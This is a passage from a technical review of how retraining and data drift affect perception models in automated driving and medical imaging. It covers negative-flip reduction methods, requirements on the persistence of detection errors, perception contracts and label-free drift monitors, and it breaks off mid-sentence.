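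Yan and colleagues trained the same design twice on ImageNet and got the lowest flip rate, 1.70%, with an ensemble of 16 networks for each of the old and new models. But a car would have to run all 16 on every frame. Zhao and colleagues instead train a single network to imitate an ensemble's highest logits, and report 29% fewer flips than earlier methods in an update from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50. In Ricci and colleagues' comparison on the growing class list, this approach had a flip rate of 9.07% and an overall error rate of 32.97%, both higher than those of their own method. Imitating all of the ensemble's logits gave a higher flip rate than their method, 7.61%, but a lower overall error rate, 32.13%.

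Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, average the old model with the new one. They continue training from the old model's weights θ, and then mix the two sets of weights:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The result is one model that takes no more compute to run. Engineers can choose α after training, and could raise it if users complain about new errors. The mixing works only if the two models are close together. A new model trained from scratch was three times as far from the old one, and mixtures of the two were inaccurate. Schumann and colleagues tested only text classifiers, and the method did not reduce flips in one of their three tests with added classes.

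The table compares each method with ordinary retraining.

| Method | Update | Negative flip rate | Error rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Same network, same images | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.29% → 30.47% | Old model's outputs during training |
| Focal distillation | Larger network | 4.89% → 2.90% | 25.85% → 26.32% | Same |
| Ensembles of 16 | Same network, same images | 6.44% → 1.70% | 30.29% → 25.98% | 16 networks in use |
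| Margin-preserving training | Twice as many classes | 9.15% → 6.09% | 32.88% → 32.76% | A second new model for reference |
| Weight interpolation | 50% more text data | 3.3% → 1.4% | 16.6% → 16.6% | Storing the old weights |

The rows come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All the image results are for classifiers that name one object per picture. A driving detector also has to draw a box around each object, and shifting a box by a few pixels can turn a correct detection into a miss.

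Engineers can also treat the flip rate as a limit and improve the model within it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for a model that gains the option of declining to answer. A refusal that replaces a correct answer counts as a negative flip, and the method uses held-out images to set how readily the model may refuse. A perception specification could set a similar limit, such as "at most 0.5% negative flips against the released version". The new model in the 10,000-object example would exceed that limit.

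### Repairing a car classifier at Fujitsu

Customers used to ordinary software may expect an update to break nothing. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried to meet that expectation at Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, and describe the work in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*. Their network sorted 10,186 pictures of cars, collected with security uses in mind, into seven classes.

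The tool repairs the network without retraining it. It looks for weights that strongly affect the output on pictures the network gets wrong but not on those it gets right, then searches for better values for those weights alone. The search rewards each repaired picture and each picture that stays correct, and a setting controls how much the pictures that stay correct count. The experiment covered 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each.

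For cars seen from the front or back, some settings repaired pictures without breaking any, although accuracy improved only slightly. This also worked under simulated drift, with such views rare in training and common later, but there were even fewer repairs. For partly hidden cars, some settings kept overall accuracy from falling, but none avoided negative flips, perhaps because objects can hide a car in so many ways. Raising the weight on intact successes consistently reduced both negative flips and repairs. Requiring no negative flips on either training or test data often left only 0 or 1 repairs.

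Even the results with no flips are probably optimistic. Nakagawa and colleagues searched the settings by hand and report those with the fewest flips on the test pictures, so flips might well appear on new pictures. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee there will be no flips on unseen data.

### Losing robustness while accuracy improves

An update can also damage a quality that the specification doesn't cover, such as resistance to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) took seven published classifiers built to resist such attacks and considered replacing each with each of the others. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2–6% of all test images were safe from attack with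 the old model but not with the new one.

They then applied Yan and colleagues' method to ten of these updates. On average, it lowered the error rate by 4.6 points and negative flips by 1.6, but it raised the error rate under attack by 15 points. In the worst case, the error rate under attack rose from 41% to 84%, and a maker who tested only accuracy and negative flips would have released that model as a clear improvement.

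Most of the damage probably came from fine-tuning on ordinary images. When Angioni and colleagues used the same method but added attacked images to the training data, the average loss shrank to 4.4 points. Their own method, which also keeps the new model close to an already robust one, reduced the loss to 0.3 points but removed fewer flips on ordinary images.

### When someone else retrains the model

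A company that buys image recognition as an online service may not know when the provider has retrained the model. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) sent the same labelled datasets to commercial services in April 2020 and April 2021. Accuracy changed by more than 1 percentage point, sometimes for the worse, in 12 of the 36 pairs of service and dataset. Ten of those changes were in speech and text services. The other two were among the 12 pairs that involved images, all of which tested recognition of emotions in faces.

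Image tagging, in which a service lists the objects in a picture, was much less stable. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) compared three tagging services between October 2020 and February 2022. Everypixel's accuracy on COCO fell by more than 20 points, so Google's service overtook it. An update to Google's service lowered its accuracy by 1% on one dataset and raised it by 3.7% on another. The same update could therefore have helped or harmed a buyer, depending on the buyer's pictures.

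Answers also changed where accuracy stayed the same. On one set of faces, Microsoft's accuracy was 71.7% in all three years, although about 3% of its answers differed between years. At most half of those changes can be negative flips, because constant accuracy requires an equal number of positive flips. These measurements show that bought services can change substantially, but they are more than four years old, so they don't show how often current services do.

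A buyer can check a service for changes by sending it the same labelled images at regular intervals and keeping every answer. Because each query costs money, Chen, Cai and colleagues developed a method that concentrates queries on the groups of cases where the service's answers vary most. It needed up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling to estimate how often the service confuses each class with each other class. These estimates are more informative than overall accuracy, but changes to individual answers can still cancel out within a class, so the buyer also needs to compare the answers case by case.

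### Does preventing flips preserve old mistakes?

A model that stays close to its predecessor may also repeat its errors. Focal distillation can encourage this, because α makes the new model imitate the old one even on images the old one got wrong. Yan and colleagues tried having the new model imitate only the old model's right answers, with α = 0 and β = 1, but the flip rate was 5.25%, compared with 2.75% when both α and β were 1.

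Their published figures allow an estimate of how many corrections the method gives up. Since the new error rate equals the old one plus negative flips minus positive flips,

$$\text{positive flips} = \text{old error rate} - \text{new error rate} + \text{negative flips}$$

For the update to a larger network, this gives positive flips of 30.24 − 25.85 + 4.89 = 9.3% without focal distillation and 6.8% with it. The table lists the results of the same calculation for three updates, as shares of all test images.

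| Update | New mistakes avoided | Old mistakes left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, same images | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Larger network | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Larger network and twice the data | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The objection therefore holds for this method, and it matters most when the new model would have been much better than the old one. It applies to some methods more than others. Ricci and colleagues' training slightly increased the corrections on old classes, from 6.3% to 7.0% by the same formula, but gave worse results on the new classes.

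Training a new detector to imitate the old one is also risky when the labelling rules have changed. The old detector in the scooter example reported only 15 of 60 riders, so a penalty for departing from its outputs would push the new detector towards missing riders too. Engineers would have to leave those images out of the penalty, or at least check the old detector's outputs against the new labels.

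A pedestrian the car fails to detect is in the same danger whether or not the old model would also have missed them. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the maker should choose the model that makes the fewest. Preventing flips is worth making more mistakes overall only where a new mistake does more harm than an old one, for instance because engineers have tuned the tracking or braking software around the old model's errors. According to the table, a new mistake would have to be about 1.2 times as harmful as an old one to justify focal distillation in the update to a larger network, and about 4.6 times as harmful when the training data also doubled.

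## Which requirements elsewhere in the system depend on the old model's errors?

Braking software can depend on how a detector's misses are spread over time as well as on how many there are. Suppose the car with the invented pedestrian detector brakes only if it detects a pedestrian in at least three of five consecutive frames, so that a single false alarm cannot trigger the brakes. If the detector finds the pedestrian in each frame with probability *s*, independently of the other frames, the brake fails when there are two detections or fewer:

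$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}s^k(1-s)^{5-k}$$

Real misses are often not independent. A detector that misses someone in a dark coat will probably miss them in the next frame too. The table shows how much this matters.

| Sensitivity per frame | Pattern of misses | Brake fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Independent | 0.86% |
| 0.80 | Independent | 5.8% |
| 0.90 | 2% of pedestrians missed in all five frames, other misses independent | 2.5% |
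| 0.90 | Every miss lasts all five frames | 10% |
| 0.92 | Every miss lasts all five frames | 8% |

If the system requirement allows the brake to fail for at most 1% of pedestrians, the detector in the first row meets it. A retrained model like the one in the last row has a higher sensitivity and easily meets the component requirement of 0.90, but with it the brake fails eight times as often as the system requirement allows. Testing on separate frames cannot reveal the problem, and neither can counting negative flips on those frames, because both ignore which frames are consecutive.

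### What trackers and planners rely on

Between the detector and the brakes there is usually a tracker, which links detections from successive frames into one object and estimates its speed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through an example from Salay and colleagues in which a car approaches a stopped car. The paper assumes that the tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses and calculates that five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector's sensitivity is 0.90 and its misses are independent, the chance of missing the stopped car in all of a given 14 frames is 10⁻¹⁴. If each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the sensitivity can still be 0.90, but the chance becomes 0.1 × 0.8¹³, or about 0.5%.

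*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) studied such effects in simulation. The researchers replaced the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a program that generates chosen kinds of error. In one test, Apollo followed another vehicle to a red light while the program hid that vehicle at random. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but raising it further made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. If the gaps were short enough, Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate.

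When a pedestrian walked across the car's path, the program reported them in every frame, a sensitivity of 100%, but sometimes lost the track, so Apollo treated the same person as a new object. As the chance of losing the track approached one half, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. When a pedestrian stood in the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception, so no requirement on the detector could have made that case safe. These errors were artificial and the tests used one old version of Apollo, so the 75% can't be assumed to hold for other cars.

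*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports a similar problem in highway driving. When perception lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds (four frames at ten frames per second), the controller treated it as newly detected once it reappeared. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

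The planner's settings also affect which misses are dangerous. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) compares two cars travelling at 14 metres per second. One brakes gently for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop, while the other needs about 20. For the gentle car, the worst miss is an obstacle 30 metres away, because it would hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even after detecting it. An update that softens the braking can therefore make a detector requirement inadequate even if the detector stays the same.

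Average scores are still informative. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that common detection metrics correlate strongly with performance in closed-loop driving, where the car's actions affect what it encounters next. A detector with better scores will therefore probably improve driving. But a correlation across many detectors allows exceptions, and the study used only one planner.

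Engineers can also adapt the rest of the system to each new model. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, warn that a more accurate update can cause failures in a larger pipeline. But *Fixes That Fail* (2021) shows that improving one model can worsen the models that use its output, even after engineers retrain them all.

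### Requirements on sequences of frames

One remedy is to write down the pattern of detections that the tracker and the brakes need. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic for this purpose in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. Their motivating example is the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her, but its perception software did not classify her consistently, so the car could not predict her path.

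Their first example requires that a new object get a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. For an object that already has a class, the formula is essentially

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\ \Box\,\forall b.\ \big((\mathcal{F}-x\ge 1\ \wedge\ b=a)\Rightarrow C(b)=C(a)\big)$$

The symbol □ means "in every frame from now on", @*x* stores the frame in which *a* appears, 𝓕 − *x* counts the frames since then, and *C* gives the class. The rule requires an object to have the same class in any later frame where it appears. In a sequence of six KITTI frames, a detector broke this rule by classifying one object as a cyclist twice, then as a pedestrian, then as a cyclist again. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that a less strict version could require the right class in at least four of five frames.

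Some formulas can be checked without ground truth, such as the rule that every 3D box must contain at least one lidar point. The hypothetical brake's condition needs ground truth because it requires every labelled pedestrian within 50 metres to have at least three detections in any five consecutive frames.

The formulas stay the same after retraining, but engineers have to run the new detector and the tracker over recorded drives and check every formula again. The recordings have to be continuous, because separate frames don't show sequences. Checking arbitrary formulas can be very slow, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a large group that a program can check in polynomial time. They also found inconsistent labels in public driving datasets, so when a check uses ground truth, a violation may be the annotators' mistake.

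A change to the tracker or the brakes can require new formulas. If engineers require four detections before braking instead of three, a detector that satisfies the old formula may no longer be good enough.

### Contracts that bound the error

A formula can show that the outputs on some recordings had the right pattern, but not how likely the car is to stop. Engineers need to combine a description of the detector's errors with a model of the controller and the car to calculate that probability.

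A perception contract is a bound on the component's errors, for example that its distance estimates are never more than 2 metres off. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) requires that the bound cover everything the real component does in at least part of its environment, and that the whole system stay safe with any errors the bound allows. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learned such a bound from data for a small drone's vision software. For each estimate, the bound gives a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. A controller that used these sets landed the drone safely, while one without them failed.

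A contract that bounds a perception model's errors can save work after retraining. If the new model's measured errors stay within the old bound, the safety proof for the rest of the system still applies. Otherwise, engineers need a new bound and a new proof, and perhaps a more cautious controller. They have to measure the errors on data from current conditions, since drift can push even an unchanged model's errors outside the bound. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats validating a guarantee in the deployment environment as a separate step from proving it.

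Another approach describes the errors by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability *C*(*y*, *x*) that the component reports class *y* when the true class is *x*. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use it to calculate how likely a car is to meet a system requirement. If the controller *K* moves the car from state *s* to *K*(*s*, *y*) after report *y*, the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* is

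$$\Pr(s\to s') = \sum_{y:\,K(s,y)=s'} C(y,x)$$

These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Software called a model checker then calculates the probability that the car stops where it should.

In their example, a car must stop just before a pedestrian on the pavement. The component reports the pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15, and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. A car that starts at the top speed has to slow down at every one of ten steps. It also slows down for "other object", so that confusion does no harm in the first nine steps, but the last report must be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is therefore

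$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9\times\tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.09$$

(The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

Retraining can change every entry in the matrix even if overall accuracy stays the same. Engineers keep the model of the controller but have to re-estimate the matrix, rebuild the chain and rerun the model checker. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) estimated two matrices for a network that guides a taxiing aircraft, using 11,108 test samples. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate description of the errors for each environmental condition. Engineers could reuse these descriptions if only the mix of day and night changed, but would need to replace all of them after retraining.

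Estimates from limited data can also be wrong. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in an emergency-braking system with a YOLO11 detector. The paper divides the distance to the obstacle into bands and calculates a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. For 95% confidence overall with 20 bands, each interval needs 99.75% confidence. The paper then widens the intervals because the detection probability also varies within a band.

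They estimated the intervals from 181,000 simulated observations and compared the resulting predictions with 500 braking runs, 330 of which ended in a crash. Their predicted range for the probability of safe braking contained the range measured in those runs for every band width they tried. A simpler method without confidence intervals never did. A maker who retrains the detector would have to collect the observations again, though a simulator makes this fairly easy.

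Both the confusion-matrix method and Cleaveland and colleagues' method assume that the chance of a miss depends on the current situation and not on whether the detector missed the previous frame. For the hypothetical brake, this assumption gives a failure rate of 0.86% even with the detector for which the true rate is 10%. Engineers could add the recent history of misses to the model, but they would then need enough continuous recordings to estimate how long misses last.

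### How persistence enters a lane-keeping requirement

Shahbeigi and colleagues do account for persistent errors in the lane-keeping requirements described earlier, which they derived in a case study at the University of York. For a car 1.8 metres wide driving at 31 metres per second in a 3.7-metre lane, the probability that an error reaches the earlier limit of 143 frames in a row must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

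They assume that errors become more likely as a run continues, by a factor *k* of 1.05 per frame. They do not print the full formula, but their result matches the following one, where *p* is the probability of an error in the first frame:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} p\,k^{\,i} = p^{143}\,k^{10153} < 6\times10^{-10}$$

The required accuracy depends heavily on *k*:

| Factor *k* | Largest allowed *p* | Required accuracy |
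|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (independent errors) | 0.86 | 14% |
| 1.05 (the case study) | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| 1.10 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

A retrained lane detector could therefore be as accurate as the old one but need a much stricter requirement, because its errors last longer. Since the case study assumes a value for *k* instead of measuring it, a maker would have to estimate *k* for both the old model and the new one. The formula also overstates the risk. With *k* = 1.05 and *p* = 0.027, the factor for a single frame exceeds 1 after about 75 frames, which is impossible for a probability.

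Another limit in the case study seems to leave out persistence altogether. The detector must not go 94 consecutive frames without reporting a lane marking, from which Shahbeigi and colleagues derive that at most 79.8% of frames may lack a reported marking. This limit assumes independent frames, for which the probability of 94 such frames in a row is 0.798⁹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. With *k* = 1.05, the limit would be about 8%. The required sensitivity and precision depend partly on this limit, so they too may be valid only for a detector with short gaps.

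In the case study, any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and requires repeating the safety process. If a retrained detector always misses the markings at one motorway junction, good average accuracy does not make that failure acceptable.

### Requirements debt

Keeping all these assumptions up to date takes work that companies may postpone. Saeeda and Abraham, in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, study this as a form of debt. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 and describe several ways in which it builds up:

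- Semantic drift occurs when the written requirements no longer match what the retrained system does.
- A validation backlog grows when software updates arrive faster than engineers can verify them.
- Calibration debt arises when a sensor changes and engineers postpone recalibrating the software that combines the sensors' data.

An engineer at the robotaxi company Cruise said the main requirement is that any regression "is justified by an improvement somewhere else". That is sensible if the regression and the improvement are comparable. It is riskier if the tracker relies on what got worse, because the problem then appears in another team's component.

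Saeeda and Abraham propose debt registers, which list pending re-validations and gaps in compliance, but they do not test whether registers help. For the invented car, an entry could record that the three-of-five rule assumes short gaps, and that engineers last checked this on the previous model but have not yet checked it on the new one. Such a register would take little work to keep, but it can only contain dependencies that someone has noticed.

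The interviews are better evidence that practitioners see requirements changing than that these mechanisms cause failures. Many of the published quotations describe new technology, and the link to a particular kind of debt is Saeeda and Abraham's interpretation. The study does not measure how much debt any company has or what it costs. The paper reports a sample of 13 companies, but its list of participants includes only 11. Most of these companies work in or with the Swedish car industry.

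### When perception and planning are one model

A requirement on the detector can be tested directly only if the system has a detector. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) contrasts the traditional design, in which engineers can replace each module separately, with end-to-end systems, which learn perception, prediction and planning together. If such a system produces no list of objects, nobody can directly test whether it finds 90% of pedestrians. Older requirements may also conflict with the new design, a problem Saeeda and Abraham call architectural debt.

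Training everything together removes part of the problem with the three-of-five rule, because the planning part can adapt to the perception part's new errors. But retraining can then change both parts at once, so the maker has less old evidence to reuse.

Makers can instead set requirements on the driving itself, but these are only as reliable as the test used to check them. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between how closely a model's planned path matched a recorded one and how well it drove in simulation. The UniAD model had the lowest path error in its group, leaving out models trained to imitate others, but the second-worst driving score. A newer score from the NAVSIM benchmark predicted simulated driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models, but the model it ranked third came fifth in simulation.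 A maker who retrains a model and checks only the NAVSIM score could still release one that drives worse than its predecessor.

According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the public evidence for the safety of end-to-end driving systems is mostly benchmark results, and formal verification is much less developed. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) recommends modular or hybrid designs where formal safety certification is mandatory, and modular designs where engineers must be able to trace a failure to a component. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that approving modules separately, as is done now, will reach its limits in fully autonomous cars, but it proposes an architecture that combines end-to-end learning with interfaces people can interpret.

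Component requirements also still apply wherever other software uses a perception output. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the end-to-end model TransFuser++ passes its obstacle detections and lane estimates to a separate safety layer, although the model was not designed for this. The safety layer depends on reliable detections even if the model's own planning does not use them. A retrained version could drive better but detect obstacles less reliably, so its maker has to test both.

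## How is drift detected, and how much is missed?

The surest way to check a deployed perception component is to compare its outputs with the correct answers. But nobody labels the images from an ordinary drive, and a screening service learns about some cancers only years later. Engineers therefore monitor what they can observe immediately: raw inputs, features inside the network, output scores, or operating conditions such as the weather. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes drift measurements as proxies for performance when labels are missing.

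### Raw inputs

The simplest monitors check the information stored with each image. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The clinic's software raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or an image setting falls outside the range seen before. A similar check on the machines' software version could have flagged the upgrades in Scotland on the day they happened, but not their effect on Mia's scores.

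SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares pixel values directly. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network that reads traffic signs for a simulated convoy. When the network reads a sign as "60", SafeML compares the image's pixel values with those of the training images of that sign, separately for red, green and blue. The Wasserstein distance measures how far pixel values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Random resampling then gives a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if nothing had changed. If the p-value for any colour is 0.01 or lower, the vehicle treats the reading as unreliable and switches to a simpler cruise control.

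SafeML flagged both misread signs that the paper examines in detail, in all three colours. In a table of ten cases, it flagged eight, but the network had read two of those eight correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues tested mostly misread signs and do not report how often SafeML flags ordinary ones. It could flag them often, because one photograph has a narrower range of brightness than a whole collection. The method also relies on misread signs having unusual colours. It does not use the positions of pixels, so a small sticker that makes a 3 look like an 8 would barely affect the distance.

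### A test on image features

Many monitors compare features, the numbers that a network calculates from an image before it produces an output. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested one on chest X-rays. It works as follows:

1. Run 200 reference X-rays and 200 new ones through the network, and record the 1,024 numbers that its last layer receives for each image.
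2. Compress these to 64 numbers per image, keeping the directions in which the reference images vary most.
3. Apply 256 fixed, randomly chosen wave functions, written φ, to each image's numbers. Average the results over each group and calculate the squared distance between the averages:

$$D = \big\lVert \text{mean}\,\varphi(\text{reference}) - \text{mean}\,\varphi(\text{new}) \big\rVert^2$$

4. Shuffle the 400 images into two random groups of 200 and recalculate the distance. Do this 999 times.
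5. If *b* of the shuffled distances are at least as large as *D*, the p-value is (1 + *b*)/1000. Raise an alarm if it is 0.05 or lower.

*D* approximates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that responds to changes in spread and shape as well as in the average. The shuffling shows how large *D* gets by chance.

Badea and colleagues altered X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness, and ran the test on two public networks and on those networks' logits for five diseases. In a separate experiment, they changed the features only in directions that don't affect the last layer's outputs. They then repeated the work on two newer networks and shifted the outputs on purpose.

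| Change | Alarms from features | Alarms from logits | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 30 comparisons per network | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | None |
| 30 image changes, two networks | 97% | 52% | Calibration worse in 38 of 60 cases, better in 22 |
| Features changed, outputs kept the same | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | None |
| Outputs shifted on purpose, newer networks | 0 of 6 | All 4 of the larger shifts | Predictions worse in those 4 |

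The feature test detected nearly every image change, but its alarms did not reliably indicate damage. It raised an alarm in 58 of 60 cases, but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, improved in 22 of the 60, so at least 20 alarms accompanied an improvement. This is probably because, in a typical case, about 87% of the change in the features was in directions that could not affect the five logits. The last row of the table is more worrying, because the outputs got worse and the feature test raised no alarm.

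The size of a signal was no more reliable as a general measure of harm. Badea and colleagues tried to predict the change in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Predictions based on the shift in average probability had less than half the error of a guess based on the average loss in other conditions, while predictions based on features did no better than the guess. For losses in AUC, predictions based on features did better than those based on the probability shift, which did worse than the guess.

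The first two networks had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set. The newer ones exceeded that minimum, and they also raised feature alarms for changes that left the outputs the same. The image changes were all artificial, but real drift can cause the same mismatch. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a 2024 study that used the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, had already concluded that performance alone is a poor indicator of drift and that detection depends heavily on sample size.

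A feature test also works only if the harmful change affects enough images to move the average. If a new kind of wheelchair appears in 1% of frames, a sample of 200 frames will contain about two that show it.

### Training a classifier to spot the difference

Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old data from new and test it on held-out examples. If the data hasn't changed, the classifier cannot do better than 50% on a balanced test. If its accuracy is *a*, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at least 2*a* − 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event.

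*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to road tests with the driving software held constant. The classifier distinguished different weeks in one region with 53.3% accuracy and different regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy, which implies distances of at least 7% and 33%. The paper also identifies some of the differences between weeks, such as more U-turns on changed test routes and more large vehicles cutting in.

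Giving more weight to the kinds of scene that had become more common predicted the rate of uncomfortable driving in two later periods to within 1% of its measured value. The method assumes that a given kind of scene causes discomfort as often as before. It also used recorded positions and speeds instead of images, so the result is not evidence that the test would detect a clouded lens.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

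An alarm does not show whether accuracy has dropped below the acceptance threshold. Some methods try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence scores. Engineers first calibrate the scores on labelled images. They then run the model on *N* new images and average its confidence *c* in each answer:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

Suppose a classifier had 90% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.90 at release. If its average confidence drops to 0.86 in winter, its estimated accuracy is 86%. This estimate requires no labeled winter images.

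The estimate is right only if the scores stay calibrated. If answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct only 65% of the time at night, the estimate is too high. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that methods of this type tend to overestimate performance under drift, and that the error is closely related to the shift in the mix of classes the detector reports. The paper's alternative compares that mix with the mix of labels in training. This could underestimate performance, because the mix also shifts when a car moves to a city centre and meets more pedestrians.

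Object detection is harder still, because a pedestrian the detector misses gets no box and therefore has no confidence score to include. The estimates are therefore more informative about false alarms than about misses. *LanePerf* (2025) adapts five image-classification methods to lane detection, but each must still infer errors from the model's own features or outputs, which can be very difficult. When Badea and colleagues trained a model to predict the error on each X-ray from the network's outputs, it explained only 6–8% of the variation.

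Comparing a model's output with the outputs of other models avoids relying on one model's confidence. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) uses an ensemble of models to monitor a detector of bleeding in the brain, without labels or access to the detector's internals. An ensemble can flag doubtful scans for review, but it fails when all the models make the same mistake.

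### Monitoring the operating conditions

A monitor of the operational design domain checks whether the system is still in the conditions it was built for. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes one for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The truck classifies each condition, such as whether snow is falling heavily, and compares the result with the permitted conditions. If they do not match, the truck manoeuvres to reach a safer state.

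The first step assumes that the truck detects snow. The paper suggests tracking how often it misses snowfall, but this requires an independent record of when it snowed. A second assumption is that the detector works wherever the stated conditions hold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that the limits set for a whole vehicle do not always match the limits of the data its model can handle.

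In the winter example, the hypothetical pedestrian detector always operates within its permitted conditions, but its sensitivity falls from 0.912 to 0.884. Engineers can detect this drop by tracking how often each condition occurs, as well as checking that conditions stay within limits. Suppose 36% of the pedestrians the detector reports appear at night. Since it finds 80% of pedestrians at night and 94% by day, about 40% of all pedestrians must have appeared at night, which gives an overall sensitivity of 0.884. This calculation needs no new labels, but it works only if there are few false alarms and the day and night sensitivities haven't changed.

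*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* presents a monitor that learns from a detector's mistakes which conditions to exclude. It describes each image from BDD100K by its weather, scene, time of day, brightness, contrast and similar properties, and groups similar images. Each group has a fuzzy rule, which applies more strongly the more closely an image resembles the group's typical member. The monitor classed eight of the ten groups as reliable. One of the two unreliable groups was dark city streets on clear nights.

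Engineers can read these rules and write them into the operational design domain, which they cannot do with a neural network's weights. But the monitor was of little use as an alarm. The paper's benchmark measures the share of images in which each monitor caught an error and the share in which it intervened needlessly.

| Monitor | Caught any missed object | Caught a dangerous miss | Needless interventions, dangerous misses only |
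|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% of images | 0% | 3% |
| Random guesses | 20% | 0.2% | 43% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 0.5% | 77% |

The paper's abstract claims that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but it caught none of the dangerous misses, which occurred in about 0.5% of images. Its advantage is that it rarely intervened. The paper attributes the small safety gain to the fact that the detector was already restricted to conditions in which it works reliably. That may explain the result for dangerous misses, but the detector still missed at least one object in about 41% of the images, and the monitor flagged only about one in 24 of those.

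### What every label-free monitor misses

Label-free monitors cannot detect concept drift when p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. They receive only the inputs *x* and whatever the model calculates from them, and in this case the distribution of that data stays the same. No statistical test on it can detect the change more often than it raises false alarms, however large the sample.

A revised labelling rule has the same effect. In the scooter example, sensitivity fell below the requirement, but the images, features, confidence scores and weather did not change. The maker has to learn of such a change from the rules' version number or by comparing outputs with fresh labels.

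Label-free monitors can also miss changes that they could in principle detect. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated drift in mental-health data that reduced a classifier's precision from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal.

### How long do labels take?

The same simulation included a monitor that used labels and raised an alarm when precision fell by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the alarm came soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it came several 1.7-day steps later. With labels a month late, it did not come within the simulation's 20 steps.

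Even when labels arrive promptly, there may be too few of them. Suppose a screening system's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80. A hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of confirmed cancers it needs is approximately

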